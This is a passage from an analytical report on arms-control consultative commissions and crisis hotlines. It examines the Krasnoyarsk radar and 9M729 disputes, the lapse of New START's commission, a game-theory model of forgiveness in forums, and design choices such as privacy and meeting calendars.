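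A government can also refuse a call to show anger without moving any forces, and it can easily reverse the refusal later. This explanation fits the 2023 case best. China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, met the American secretary of state in Munich two weeks after the shootdown, so Beijing was still talking to Washington while it withheld military contact. But the caller cannot tell a deliberate refusal from confusion or a broken connection. If the next incident involves shots instead of a balloon, American commanders might mistake a silence meant as a rebuke for preparation to attack.

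These explanations are compatible, and the Chinese deliberations are secret, but the timing suggests that Beijing's willingness to talk depends heavily on the state of relations. In September 2024, after military contacts resumed, Admiral Paparo, by then commander of American forces in the region, held a first call with General Wu Yanan, who commanded the Chinese forces responsible for the South China Sea.

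China's practice on missile launches supports the same conclusion. China has a launch-notification agreement with Russia, so its officers can evidently handle agreed, routine notices. It has no such agreement with the United States, and reportedly gave Washington little warning before testing a submarine-launched missile on 6 July 2026. Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* reports that Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Papua New Guinea got several hours' notice. In August more than 40 countries asked all governments to give at least 24 hours' notice, stating the type of missile, the launch area and the direction of flight. China rejected the request. The United States has also proposed launch notices and a crisis line among the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, but by May 2026 it had not won their agreement.

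### What a usable line needs

Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that a government must be able to count on someone answering and quickly passing the message to the responsible agencies. The Norwegian notice of 1995 reached a ministry that did not run the warning system, and it was not passed on to those who did. An agreement should therefore name the office that receives messages and require it to reach the people who could act on them.

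The recipient also needs enough authority for the task. Ghai and Abdullah could order their armies to stop firing. A watch officer in a notification centre does not need that power, but he must be allowed to wake a superior and to reply without waiting for a political decision. In a system as centralised as China's, leaders would have to grant this permission in advance. The designers of the US–China incident channel for AI will also face the question of how much authority to grant in advance.

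Routine messages keep people in practice and expose broken equipment before a crisis. They may also make reassurance more believable. A government planning an attack would send the same reassurance as one that had made an honest mistake, so the message alone proves little. But if years of launch notices from an office have matched what the recipient's own radars detected, the recipient has some reason to believe the next one. This probably works better for missile tests, which other states can observe, than for events inside a computer network.

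Agreed formats save time, reduce translation mistakes, and spare the sender an internal argument about how much to disclose. No list of formats will cover everything, so a hotline also needs a way to mark a free-text message as urgent. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest a special crisis notification, which would rarely be used and which the receiving system would flag at once.

The recipient has to know that a message is genuine, especially if it announces something alarming. Washington and Moscow encrypted the 1963 link with keys that only the two governments held, which made messages very difficult to forge. Authentication cannot prove that a message's contents are true, however.

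Finally, the parties should promise to acknowledge every message within a fixed time. An acknowledgement need only confirm receipt and name the office that now has the message, so a government that is angry or still unsure of the facts can send one without conceding anything. If the deadline passes without an acknowledgement, the sender knows to try another route, such as an embassy or a third country.

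## What happens when a violation is deliberate or relations collapse?

A promise to acknowledge every message helps after an accident, when both governments want to know what happened, but much less when one government knows what it did and intends to keep doing it. The Soviet Union defended an illegally placed radar for six years before conceding. Russia never conceded over its 9M729 cruise missile, and the United States left the INF Treaty. Under New START, Russia stopped attending the consultative commission and then suspended the treaty.

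### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed each side to build large early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward. A radar placed inland could track missiles as they crossed the country and guide interceptors toward them. Because these radars take years to build, a government planning an illegal nationwide defence would have to start with them. The other side would therefore have time to notice.

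In the early 1980s the United States detected a radar of this kind under construction near Krasnoyarsk. It stood 500 miles inland and pointed across Siberia, according to Time's *A report on arms infractions*. American delegates raised it privately in the Standing Consultative Commission in 1983, but two newspaper columnists had already accused the Soviet Union of a violation that July. Hamm cited their column in *Soviet SALT Cheating*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation. He urged the administration to publicise such Soviet activities and wanted the United States to abandon the ABM Treaty unless Moscow could refute the evidence.

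The radar's purpose was harder to establish than its position. Podvig and Woolf conclude that the Soviet Union built it to warn of missile attacks and chose the site for convenience, which apparently mattered more than the treaty. They think it could not have guided interceptors effectively, so the breach had doubtful military significance. But the Reagan White House's *NSDD 202*, a presidential directive on Soviet noncompliance, argues that a minor violation can become a precedent for a more threatening one if nobody responds.

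The accusation was also politically useful to the administration, which had just announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to defend the whole United States against missiles. The plan was itself incompatible with the ABM Treaty, and Podvig and Woolf note that Soviet cheating gave officials an argument against its opponents. This helps explain why Soviet officials might have doubted that a concession would end the matter, though it does not weaken the case against the radar.

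Soviet delegates answered that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed. They also suggested a definition of a country's "periphery" that would have covered the site. By the spring of 1985 they were arguing that nobody could find a violation before the radar began to operate. This argument was weak because the rule concerned a radar's location and orientation, which were both visible during construction. The delegates called stopping work or dismantling the radar "out of the question".

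### What else was on the table in 1985

The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985) contains the options American agencies prepared for the commission's twenty-ninth session, due to open on 9 October 1985. It covers six existing Soviet complaints and seventeen American topics, including the answer to a Soviet proposal on dismantling submarines. A covering memorandum describes the executive branch as "once again highly fractured" over its plans for the commission.

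The agencies did agree about the Krasnoyarsk radar. The delegation would repeat the president's finding that it was a violation and demand that the Soviet Union dismantle it. It would "avoid detailed technical discussions", including any about tracking objects in space, and would not renew an offer to have experts discuss the radar's use in crewed spaceflight. If the Soviet side offered nothing new, the American commissioner could drop the subject for that session and note that it remained open.

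Other American complaints were so vague that Soviet delegates could easily avoid answering them. The ABM Treaty prohibited systems for rapidly reloading missile launchers. At the spring session, American delegates said Soviet crews had reloaded some launchers in a "relatively short" time during 1983. The Soviet commissioner remarked that this could mean an hour, a day or a year. The US defense secretary's office now wanted to give the Soviet side a date. The director of central intelligence thought this would reveal too much about American intelligence, and argued that Soviet test crews must already know when they had reloaded the launchers. The State Department and the government's arms-control agency did not want to discuss the word "rapid" until American officials had agreed on what it meant.

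The Americans had also expressed concern about research on air-defence missiles that might intercept some ballistic missiles. Soviet delegates replied that they could not give a substantive answer because they did not know what the concern was based on. The agencies recommended letting the delegation name the missile, the SA-X-12, at the October session.

A similar problem held up resolution of the dispute over telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. Soviet engineers were encrypting much of it, which the United States considered a violation of SALT II. The treaty had never entered into force, but both governments said they were observing it. Soviet delegates asked which channels the Americans needed for verification. The Americans would not say, presumably because answering would have revealed how they analysed Soviet missiles. The Soviet question seemed reasonable,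 but a government that wanted to hide its missiles would have asked it too.

The agencies disagreed about whether to keep pressing complaints when the evidence had weakened. The Soviet Union had promised to build no more than 30 Backfire bombers a year, and American analysts now put production at about 28, give or take several. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the American commissioner wanted to postpone the subject. The defense secretary's office wanted to continue, because it thought production had been too high in earlier years and the bomber could still reach the United States.

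They also disagreed about what belonged in the commission. American delegates had brought up the treaty banning biological weapons at nine sessions in a row, and Soviet delegates had objected that the commission had no responsibility for it. The State Department agreed with the objection and wanted to use other diplomatic channels. Each repetition took little time, but members have more reasons to stay away from a forum that accepts unrelated accusations.

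Soviet delegates complained about American missiles in Western Europe and the Strategic Defense Initiative. They also objected to new early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain, which were not on the edge of the United States. Podvig and Woolf think this objection had some technical merit, but the Soviet Union never managed to use it to win concessions over Krasnoyarsk.

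Even in these conditions, the commission settled one problem. In June 1985 the two sides signed the understanding restricting simultaneous tests of air-defence and ABM equipment. According to the CIA paper, American intelligence had seen no more of the restricted tests by September, though it still saw two other kinds of simultaneous activity. The Soviet Union could comply by changing a test schedule, which was much easier than pulling down a radar.

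### Did the commission bury violations?

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger thought the United States had spent too long talking about violations. In 1985 he called the commission's work "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept", according to *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times.

Weinberger set out what he wanted instead in letters to Reagan. In one, he urged the president not to promise that the United States would keep observing SALT II (Los Angeles Times, 1985). The New York Times printed that letter in full on 16 November 1985, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Geneva (Office of the Historian, *SDI and Strategic Modernization*). After the summit, Weinberger wrote again, arguing that earlier administrations had encouraged violations by failing to respond forcefully, and that Washington now had to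 show that arms control agreements "cannot be violated with impunity" (*Letter From Secretary of Defense Weinberger to President Reagan*).

Weinberger proposed a package of penalties costing about half a billion dollars. The United States would keep two old missile submarines that the SALT limits would have required it to dismantle, and replace 50 Minuteman II missiles with the more capable Minuteman III. It would also encrypt its own missile tests, as the Soviet Union did, and do more research on defences against chemical and biological weapons. All of these steps except the research would have gone beyond what the SALT agreements allowed. Weinberger pointed out that the United States could reverse them if the Soviet Union began to comply. He expected the Soviet Union to respond by keeping some old launchers, but not by greatly enlarging its forces. The plan gave the commission no part in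 deciding whether the Soviet Union had complied.

The opinion article blames Weinberger for the commission's failure. Its author, who had worked at the arms-control agency, claims that Weinberger ordered General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner, to use the meetings only to accuse the Soviet Union and forbade him to explore doubtful cases. The instructions on Krasnoyarsk fit this description fairly well, but other parts of the CIA paper contradict it. The agencies planned to ask how many Bison bombers the Soviet Union had converted into tankers and how an observer could tell the tankers from the bombers. The commissioner also proposed negotiating temporary procedures for counting weapons, to settle several complaints together.

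Publicity was another obstacle. Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that the administration played down the commission between 1981 and 1985 and that press reports of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder. Soviet officials in Geneva who had denied a violation would have been more embarrassed to correct it once the accusation was public.

In 1979 Robert Buchheim and Sidney Graybeal, former American heads of the commission, gave the main defence of its methods. They told senators that private discussion had led to an explanation or a change of practice in every case the United States raised. After Weinberger's attack, Graybeal conceded part of the criticism. In *Improving the Utility and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission*, Graybeal and Krepon (1988) acknowledge that the forum had not satisfactorily resolved Krasnoyarsk and other complaints, and that these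 failures contributed to Reagan's decision in May 1986 to stop observing the SALT limits. Their title suggests that they wanted to repair the commission rather than abolish it.

American officials publicised the Krasnoyarsk radar from 1984 in their reports on Soviet compliance, so Weinberger's image of a carpet doesn't fit that case. His complaint about delay was better founded. Soviet delegates could come to Geneva twice a year, repeat that the radar was for space tracking and go home while construction continued. The commission had no power to stop the work, and each session that ended without a decision gave the builders another six months.

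The Soviet Union met the same limit when it challenged American conduct. After Reagan announced his decision in May 1986, the Soviet Union asked for a special session to discuss it, and the United States agreed to hold one that July, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. The session did not change American policy, and the United States exceeded the SALT II limits later that year. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*, Poindexter gave Reagan a text explaining that years of effort in the commission and through senior diplomats had been "to no avail".

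### How the radar dispute ended

In 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of the US Congress visit the radar. They reported that its position and direction conflicted with the treaty, but largely agreed that it could not manage a missile defence. They also doubted that it would be much use for tracking objects in space, which undermined the main Soviet argument. Soviet representatives in the commission eventually had to concede that it was poorly suited to space tracking. Podvig and Woolf base this on a later interview with Victor Koltunov, who represented Russia in the commission.

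The Soviet Union then suggested it might freeze construction or point the radar in another direction. The United States insisted that the radar be completely dismantled, and repeated its complaint at the treaty's 1988 review conference and in meetings between senior officials. American negotiators reportedly warned that the Senate might not accept START while the radar was standing. Gorbachev had made nuclear disarmament an important part of his programme, so he now had a strong reason to settle. In September 1989 he agreed to dismantle the radar, and the next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty.

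Podvig and Woolf credit the commission with starting the discussion and giving both sides a common understanding of the complaint, although the final settlement came from outside the commission. The repeated questions also weakened the Soviet explanation until Soviet delegates could no longer fully defend it. None of this would have been enough if Gorbachev had not wanted START. It also mattered that the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty during the dispute, against Hamm's advice, because the Soviet Union still had an agreement to return to.

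### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles according to their range, which is harder to observe than a radar's location. The American case against Russia's 9M729 missile depended on two sets of tests. American officials said Russia first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to a distance of more than 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher over a shorter distance. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, but it did not allow a country to put it on a mobile ground launcher afterwards.

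Russia apparently maintained that the missile in the long-range tests was a different one. The dispute was therefore about whether the two missiles were identical, which satellite pictures of a launcher could not show. Podvig and Woolf believe the United States had convincing evidence that the missiles were identical. It shared this evidence with some NATO allies, who supported its conclusion, but never released it to Russia or the public.

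American officials first raised their concerns in diplomatic meetings with Russia in 2013, outside the treaty's Special Verification Commission. In 2014 they made the accusation public, and President Barack Obama wrote to President Vladimir Putin proposing talks. The commission did not hold a formal meeting on the matter until late 2016, and it met again in December 2017.

By then the Trump administration had named the missile, but it did not publicly describe the alleged violation until November 2018. American officials insisted they had told Russia "more than enough" to identify the missile, and Podvig and Woolf agree that Russia almost certainly knew which one they meant. But while the United States withheld an official name or a description of the alleged violation, Russia could keep replying that it had received no evidence. The agencies preparing for the 1985 session had faced the same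 choice between protecting intelligence and making a complaint that required an answer.

Russia denied testing any ground-launched missile to a forbidden range, and brought three main counter-charges:

- The United States used missiles of intermediate range as targets when it tested its defences.
- American armed drones were in effect ground-launched cruise missiles.
- The Mk 41 launchers at American missile-defence sites on land could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, as the same launchers did on ships.

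The United States rejected all three. Russia had raised the first two as early as 2000 and 2001, so it did not invent them to answer the complaint about the 9M729. A commission might have handled the third well, for instance by agreeing on a visible difference between land and sea launchers. By then, neither government seemed willing to make such an arrangement.

One reason is that the Obama administration apparently wanted Russia to admit the violation, even if it called the violation inadvertent, before discussing how to correct it. In the 1970s, the commission had often avoided this problem by letting a government stop an activity while denying that it had done anything wrong. Russia might have rejected even a face-saving offer. It had expressed doubts about the INF Treaty for years, and a missile its troops already had was harder to give up than one still being tested.

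In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach, a violation serious enough to justify ending a treaty. The following month the Russian defence ministry displayed the missile's launch canister and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres, just inside the limit, but nobody could confirm that figure from the canister. The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

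The Special Verification Commission therefore did less than its predecessor had done over Krasnoyarsk. The two governments repeated their positions there but never agreed there on the basic facts. Podvig and Woolf think that the late start and the secrecy hindered discussion, and that the treaty would have made it difficult anyway. The treaty's definition of a cruise missile's range was vague, and its inspections had ended in 2001. An earlier meeting with better evidence might have shown whether Russia was willing to negotiate, but it could not have made Russia withdraw the missile.

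### The end of New START's commission

For its first decade, New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission dealt mainly with routine matters, such as the exchanges of flight data described earlier. The parties were to meet at least twice a year unless they agreed otherwise. They kept the treaty working despite never settling a dispute over US submarine launch tubes and B-52 bombers. The United States had altered some of these so that they no longer counted toward the treaty's limits, and Russia said in 2018 that it could not confirm the changes had made them unusable for nuclear weapons.

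Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the delegations last met in October 2021. Russia invaded Ukraine four months later. In August 2022 it temporarily barred American inspectors from its sites, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from working on equal terms. A consultative commission could reasonably try to resolve a practical complaint like this, about visas and flights.

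The two governments arranged to meet in Cairo from 29 November 2022. The day before, Russia postponed the session without proposing a new date. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, complained that the Americans wanted to talk only about resuming inspections and were ignoring Russian priorities. He also said the war in Ukraine had affected the decision.

In January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing both inspections and a commission meeting. Because the treaty required regular sessions, the United States could cite Russia's absence as a breach. China faced no such charge when it suspended the maritime talks, since the 1998 agreement allowed a party to miss a meeting. The stricter rule made Russia's refusal easier to document, but it did not get the Russian delegation to return.

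Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and said any future talks should take account of British and French nuclear weapons. Delegates who met to discuss inspection procedures had no authority over the war or other countries' forces. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits, but without inspections and data exchanges the United States had to rely much more on its own intelligence to check whether it did.

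New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to observe its numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections or meetings of the commission, so it would not have restored a place to discuss doubtful cases.

No public agreement appears to have given the commission's work to another body. The launch notices and the restored military dialogue are not meant for questions about treaty compliance, and Ryabkov has declared the strategic stability talks closed. If American satellites photographed an unfamiliar Russian launcher today, officials could ask about it through an embassy or at a meeting of commanders, but they would have no treaty limit to measure it against and no regular session where Russia had to discuss it.

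Pressure from outside the forum persuaded Gorbachev to give up the radar in 1989. The United States could tell him that a treaty he wanted was at risk, and dismantling the radar did little military harm. Washington had no comparable leverage over Putin in 2018, when he doubted the value of the INF Treaty, or in 2023, when he was fighting a country that it was arming. The commissions could record a complaint, test an explanation or give a government time to change course, but whether the government changed course depended on how much it still wanted the agreement.

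## Which design choices make a forum last?

A government that no longer wants an agreement can leave any forum, however carefully designed. Design matters more when a government is undecided or has broken a rule by mistake. Treaty scholars have disagreed since the 1990s about how common such cases are. If they are common, a forum mainly needs to help the parties talk, but if most violations are deliberate, it also needs some threat of punishment.

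### Do states break treaties on purpose?

*On Compliance*, by the legal scholars Chayes and Chayes (1993), takes a more optimistic view. It assumes that states generally try to keep their treaties, partly because officials find it easier to follow an existing rule than to weigh its pros and cons every time. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove this, because there is no sensible way to count how often states obey. But they think the assumption helps explain the usual reasons for failure, which can be ambiguous wording, a government's lack of money or skill, or changes that take years to make. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half the members were fully reporting their consumption. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to do so.

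A government in that position needs someone to ask what went wrong and agree on a remedy, as delegates did in 1976 when the Soviet Union was late in dismantling its old launchers. Threats do little to help. Chayes and Chayes also think that a treaty can survive some misconduct. American police tolerate drivers who go about ten miles an hour over the speed limit, and the Reagan administration accused Moscow of many violations without seriously trying to leave the ABM Treaty. They think all of those accusations were debatable except the one about the Krasnoyarsk radar.

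Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is usually good but doubt that we can infer much from this. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by three-quarters. She attends concerts there and in a district that made no cuts, hears few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments choose which treaties to sign, and they may mostly choose ones that require little of them.

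They define a treaty's depth as how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. By this measure the early missile agreements were shallow. SALT II would have let the two arsenals grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Podvig and Woolf make a similar point about the ABM Treaty. Before the two governments signed it, the US Senate had nearly voted to end funding for missile defences, and the Soviet Union had already cut back its own programme. The Standing Consultative Commission's good record in the 1970s is less impressive if neither side had much reason to cheat.

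Deeper treaties create more temptation to cheat. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. In their model, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to support a 5 per cent cut. Even the threat of permanent retaliation supports a cut of only about 37 per cent.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom acknowledge that the INF Treaty and START look like exceptions to their argument, because both required large cuts without any formal means of enforcement. They reply that the Soviet Union was changing so fast that its earlier plans are a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. Their main example from arms control is the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which was ambitious and which several parties broke in ways that ambiguous wording cannot explain. Two American aircraft carriers came close to 36,000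 tons when the limit was 33,000, and Japan exceeded the limits repeatedly and often in secret.

Both sides of the debate cite oil tankers. From 1954, governments limited the oil that a tanker could discharge at sea, but nobody could check what a captain did there, and the limits had little effect. In 1978 they began requiring new tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, so that oil would not mix with the water they pumped out. Almost all new tankers complied. Chayes and Chayes credit a rule that port officials could easily check, while Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship, which cost its owner some $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, since officials could detain a ship only because they could see that it lacked the tanks.

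Enforcement in this sense can come from a court or a formal penalty, but also from linkage, where one side makes something the other wants depend on how the other behaves. The Krasnoyarsk dispute is hard to explain with either theory alone, because years of talks and the American linkage to START both helped end it.

### A worked example

A small calculation based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why a forum can help honest parties and how it can also help a cheat. Dai notes that this model has shaped much of the research on international institutions since the mid-1980s. The example is this report's own, and its numbers do not describe any real forum.

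Two parties play many rounds. In each round both choose, at the same time, to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points. If both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0.

Both parties play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying whatever the other did in the previous round. In 5 per cent of rounds, independently of the other, a party does the opposite of what it intended by mistake. Each sees the other's actions but not its intentions. The averages below are for the long run and weight all rounds equally.

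Suppose two parties each copy the other's last move, and one defects by accident. The other retaliates in the next round while the first cooperates, and then they swap roles. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called this "a long echo of alternating retaliations". It continues until another mistake, which may either restore peace or lead both parties to defect. After enough rounds, all four combinations of moves are equally common, regardless of how the parties started. Each party therefore averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.25 points a round, compared with the 3 it would earn without mistakes.

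The next version of the model adds a forum that meets after every round in which anyone defected. The meeting succeeds with probability q, set here to 0.5, and both parties then intend to cooperate in the next round. If it fails, they go on copying each other. Mistakes remain possible either way. In the long run, both parties cooperate in a share c of rounds, exactly one defects in a share m, and both defect in a share d.

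- **Finding m.** When both parties intend the same move, the chance that exactly one slips is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. This applies after any round in which they made the same move, whether or not the forum succeeds. After a round with one defector, the chance of another such round is 0.095 if the forum succeeds and 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 if it fails, which averages 0.5. So m = 0.095(1 − m) + 0.5m, which gives m ≈ 0.160.
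- **Finding d and c.** The chance that both defect next is 0.0025 after a round of cooperation, 0.025 after a round with one defector and 0.4525 after a round in which both defected. So d = 0.0025c + 0.025m + 0.4525d. Since the three shares add up to 1, d ≈ 0.011 and c ≈ 0.829.
- **Finding the average.** A round with one defector pays the two parties 5 and 0, or 2.5 each on average. Each party therefore earns 3c + 2.5m + d ≈ 2.90.

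The forum recovers most of the points lost to mistakes. But suppose one party cheats by defecting in every round and, for simplicity, there are no mistakes. When the forum succeeds, the honest party cooperates in the next round and the cheat earns 5 points; when it fails, the honest party retaliates and the cheat earns 1. If the forum succeeds with probability q, the cheat averages 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q points per round, which exceeds the 3 points for honest cooperation when q is above 0.5.

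| Forum's success rate (q) | Two honest parties, 5% mistakes | Constant cheat, no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.81 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.90 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2.93 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.95 | 5 |

If the cheat also makes mistakes in 5 per cent of rounds, the point at which cheating pays falls slightly, to about 0.46.

A forum that restores cooperation a quarter of the time gives honest parties most of the benefit, raising their score to 2.81. Restoring it every time would add only 0.14, while the cheat's gain would keep rising at the same rate. A forum that cannot tell mistakes from cheating should therefore forgive only some of the time, and the parties should remain free to retaliate when it fails to restore cooperation. One that could tell them apart, and succeeded 75 per cent of the time with honest parties but only 10 per cent with a cheat, would do better, giving honest parties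 2.93 and the cheat 1.4.

The model leaves out the fact that some violations matter more than others, that a state can withdraw, and that delegates remember what they have heard before. For example, American delegates heard the same explanation of the Krasnoyarsk radar for years and remembered it from one session to the next.

### Six forums compared

| | Standing Consultative Commission | Incidents at Sea review | INF Treaty commission | START commission | US–China maritime talks | New START commission |
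|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed calendar** | At least two sessions a year | Yearly, with gaps | First met on the 9M729 about three years after the US raised it | Settled the RS-24's markings in the year of its first flight test | Yearly, but easy to miss | At least two sessions a year, but none after 2021 |
| **Prior agreed rules** | Yes, with key terms undefined | Yes, but no fixed distances | Yes, but vague on cruise-missile range | Yes, in great detail | None until 2014 | Yes, in detail |
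| **Professional delegates** | Commissioners with expert staff | Naval officers | Government delegations | Government delegations | Officers and civilian officials | Government delegations |
| **Privacy** | Private, but public accusations in the 1980s | Private | Public accusation from 2014 | No public accusation over the RS-24 | Private talks, public accusations | Some decisions published; open dispute from 2022 |
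| **Narrow scope** | Mostly, until the 1980s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a wider dispute intrudes | Yes, but Russia cited wider grievances |
| **Equal exposure** | Both had weapons and radars to defend | Both navies shadowed each other | Same ban, with charges on both sides | Same limits, but the RS-24 helped only Russia | American forces operate near China much more than the reverse | Same limits, but Russia said access to sites was unequal |
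| **Independent evidence** | Each side's satellites and sensors | Film and reports from both crews | Inspections until 2001, then each side's sensors | Inspections and each side's sensors | Each side's own records | Inspections until 2020, data exchanges until 2023 |
| **Outcome** | Settled most early complaints; ended with its treaty in 2002 | Changed some practices; last announced meeting in 2021 | Dispute unresolved; treaty ended in 2019 | Relaxed a limit to avoid a dispute; treaty expired in 2009 | Suspended from 2022 to 2024, regular since | Handled routine matters for a decade; treaty expired in 2026 |

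No single design choice in the table separates the forums that lasted from those that failed. New START's commission had detailed rules and a legally binding calendar, yet Russia stopped attending, while the looser US–China talks resumed after a suspension. The table is more useful for seeing the drawbacks of each choice.

### Calendar and rules

Regular meetings let a party raise a doubtful case while it is still small. Before the Krasnoyarsk radar, the Soviet Union had built similar radars as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, arguably farther than the ABM Treaty allowed. The United States did not react. According to Chayes and Chayes, some observers thought this silence encouraged Soviet officials to build the next radar even farther inland. Regular meetings don't guarantee that anyone will speak up, but they remove the excuse that asking would cause a crisis.

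A scheduled meeting also gives an angry government something to cancel, as the United States did in 1985 and China did in 2022. Compulsory attendance did not bring Russia back to New START's commission, but a purely optional meeting is easy to skip. An agreement could let a party postpone but require it to propose a new date within a few months. Even when every party attends, a violation can continue between sessions, as construction of the radar at Krasnoyarsk did.

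Rules agreed in advance give delegates a standard for judging conduct. They had one in the launcher dispute of 1976 but not in the dispute over the SS-19. American negotiators concluded from this that treaties should be more detailed. The 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests filled two or three pages, whereas START was the size of a telephone book.

But detail also creates loopholes, and Chayes and Chayes warn that only a small group of experts may understand a detailed text well enough to use or abuse it. The RS-24 shows what such experts can do with one when both governments want to avoid a quarrel. It is probably better to write exact rules for the few things that matter most and leave the forum to settle the rest. The rules should also concern things the other side can observe. During the Strategic Defense Initiative, a legal unit in the US Defense Department checked every planned test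 against its own classified rules for staying within the ABM Treaty. These rules often relied on features of the equipment that outsiders could not see. The unit may have been conscientious, but Soviet officials had no way to know this, and the United States would hardly have accepted the same assurance from them.

### Privacy and public accountability

Privacy probably does more than any other design choice to make a forum useful day to day. It helped both governments remove the covers over their silos without admitting fault, and it lets naval officers criticise their own side.

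Secrecy makes it hard for anyone outside the forum to judge its work. Legislators who approved a limit may not learn that delegates have relaxed it. An administration that wants to protect a treaty can let complaints drop, and one that wants to destroy it can claim that the talks were useless. In either case, outsiders can't check because the records are secret. Weinberger could call the Standing Consultative Commission a carpet with violations underneath partly because so few people could see what it did.

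Publicity also sometimes helps settle a dispute. Podvig and Woolf value the congressional visit to the Krasnoyarsk radar as a public technical review. The visit's findings weakened both the Soviet explanation and the most alarming American one. Chayes and Chayes add that governments often clarify what a rule means when they argue about it in front of a wider audience.

A forum could keep its discussions private for a limited time and then publish the outcome. The parties could report how many complaints they had raised, what kinds of conduct these concerned and how many remained open. They could then release a fuller account of each case some years after closing it. There is a little evidence that a forum can survive this. The US government published accounts of the commission's cases in 1978 and 1979, and although Soviet delegates objected to the first one, they kept coming to Geneva. With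 a fixed publication date, neither side would have to decide to embarrass the other. The drawback is that delegates may speak more cautiously if they expect their words to be published.

Legislators need more than a delayed summary. If a few of them could see the kind of internal minutes that Congress did not receive in the 1970s, including decisions to drop a complaint, they could check for bias without making the talks public. They could also leak the minutes, which is presumably one reason administrations have resisted such access.

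### Insulation and authority

Delegates who deal with a narrow professional subject can often keep meeting when their governments are hardly speaking, as the US and Soviet navies did after the invasion of Afghanistan. Limiting a forum to such a subject also keeps out unrelated accusations, such as those the United States made about biological weapons in meetings of the Standing Consultative Commission.

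The same insulation limits what delegates can change. The Soviet delegates in Geneva could not have pulled down the Krasnoyarsk radar even if they had agreed with every American argument.

Founders could give a forum more authority, as governments have done in trade. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the country that lost a case could block the panel's report, and members used authorised sanctions only once. Members removed that veto when they created the World Trade Organization in the 1990s. Downs and colleagues take this as evidence that governments need stronger enforcement as they accept deeper obligations. But nuclear rivals have been unwilling to let anyone else judge their weapons programmes. Delegates would also have good reason to admit nothing if an admission could trigger an automatic penalty.

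A more realistic choice is to keep the forum insulated but agree in advance when a dispute must leave it. If delegates had not settled a complaint after, say, three sessions, they would have to send ministers a joint statement of the facts they accepted and the points they still disputed. Work can pass between the two levels, as it did in 1997, when Clinton and Yeltsin set the main terms on theatre missile defence and their delegates then finished the text. Ministers might trade the complaint for something unrelated, or quarrel over it. That risk is probably worth taking for a serious deliberate violation, because leaders can offer or withhold things the other government wants.

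This suggests a limited role for linkage. Delegates should keep unrelated disputes out of the forum, but leaders can still make a new treaty or other benefit conditional on the other side resolving the complaint. The United States did roughly this over Krasnoyarsk.

### Exposure and evidence

Parties take a forum more seriously when each expects to be accused sometimes. The 1972 naval rules protected Soviet intelligence ships as well as American ones, whereas the rules on intercepting surveillance aircraft near China have mostly protected Americans. The 1974 dismantling procedures were also one-sided, because only the Soviet Union was retiring missile launchers.

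Founders can choose subjects in which both sides have something at risk, even when they can't make the two sides' exposure equal. They should not confuse shared risk with equal numbers of complaints, which Soviet delegates sought in the 1970s.

Evidence matters because a forum that can recognise cheating can be lenient about mistakes, as in the worked example. The organisation behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Dai notes, sends its own inspectors to gather evidence, whereas Washington and Moscow each judged the other from their own data. A state that relies on its own data may refuse to show it to the accused, as the United States did over the 9M729. Inspectors can reduce this problem, but they may also see things that the host has a legitimate reason to hide.

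Detecting a violation does not ensure an effective response. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about or suspected. Podvig and Woolf explain that American and Russian negotiators normally tried to design their treaties so that a party could discover a significant violation in time to respond. A forum works better when the parties have this time, because the complaining side can spend a few sessions asking questions. If a violation could do serious harm within days, delegates would have to act on much weaker evidence or leave the matter to a hotline.

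### How much can six cases prove?

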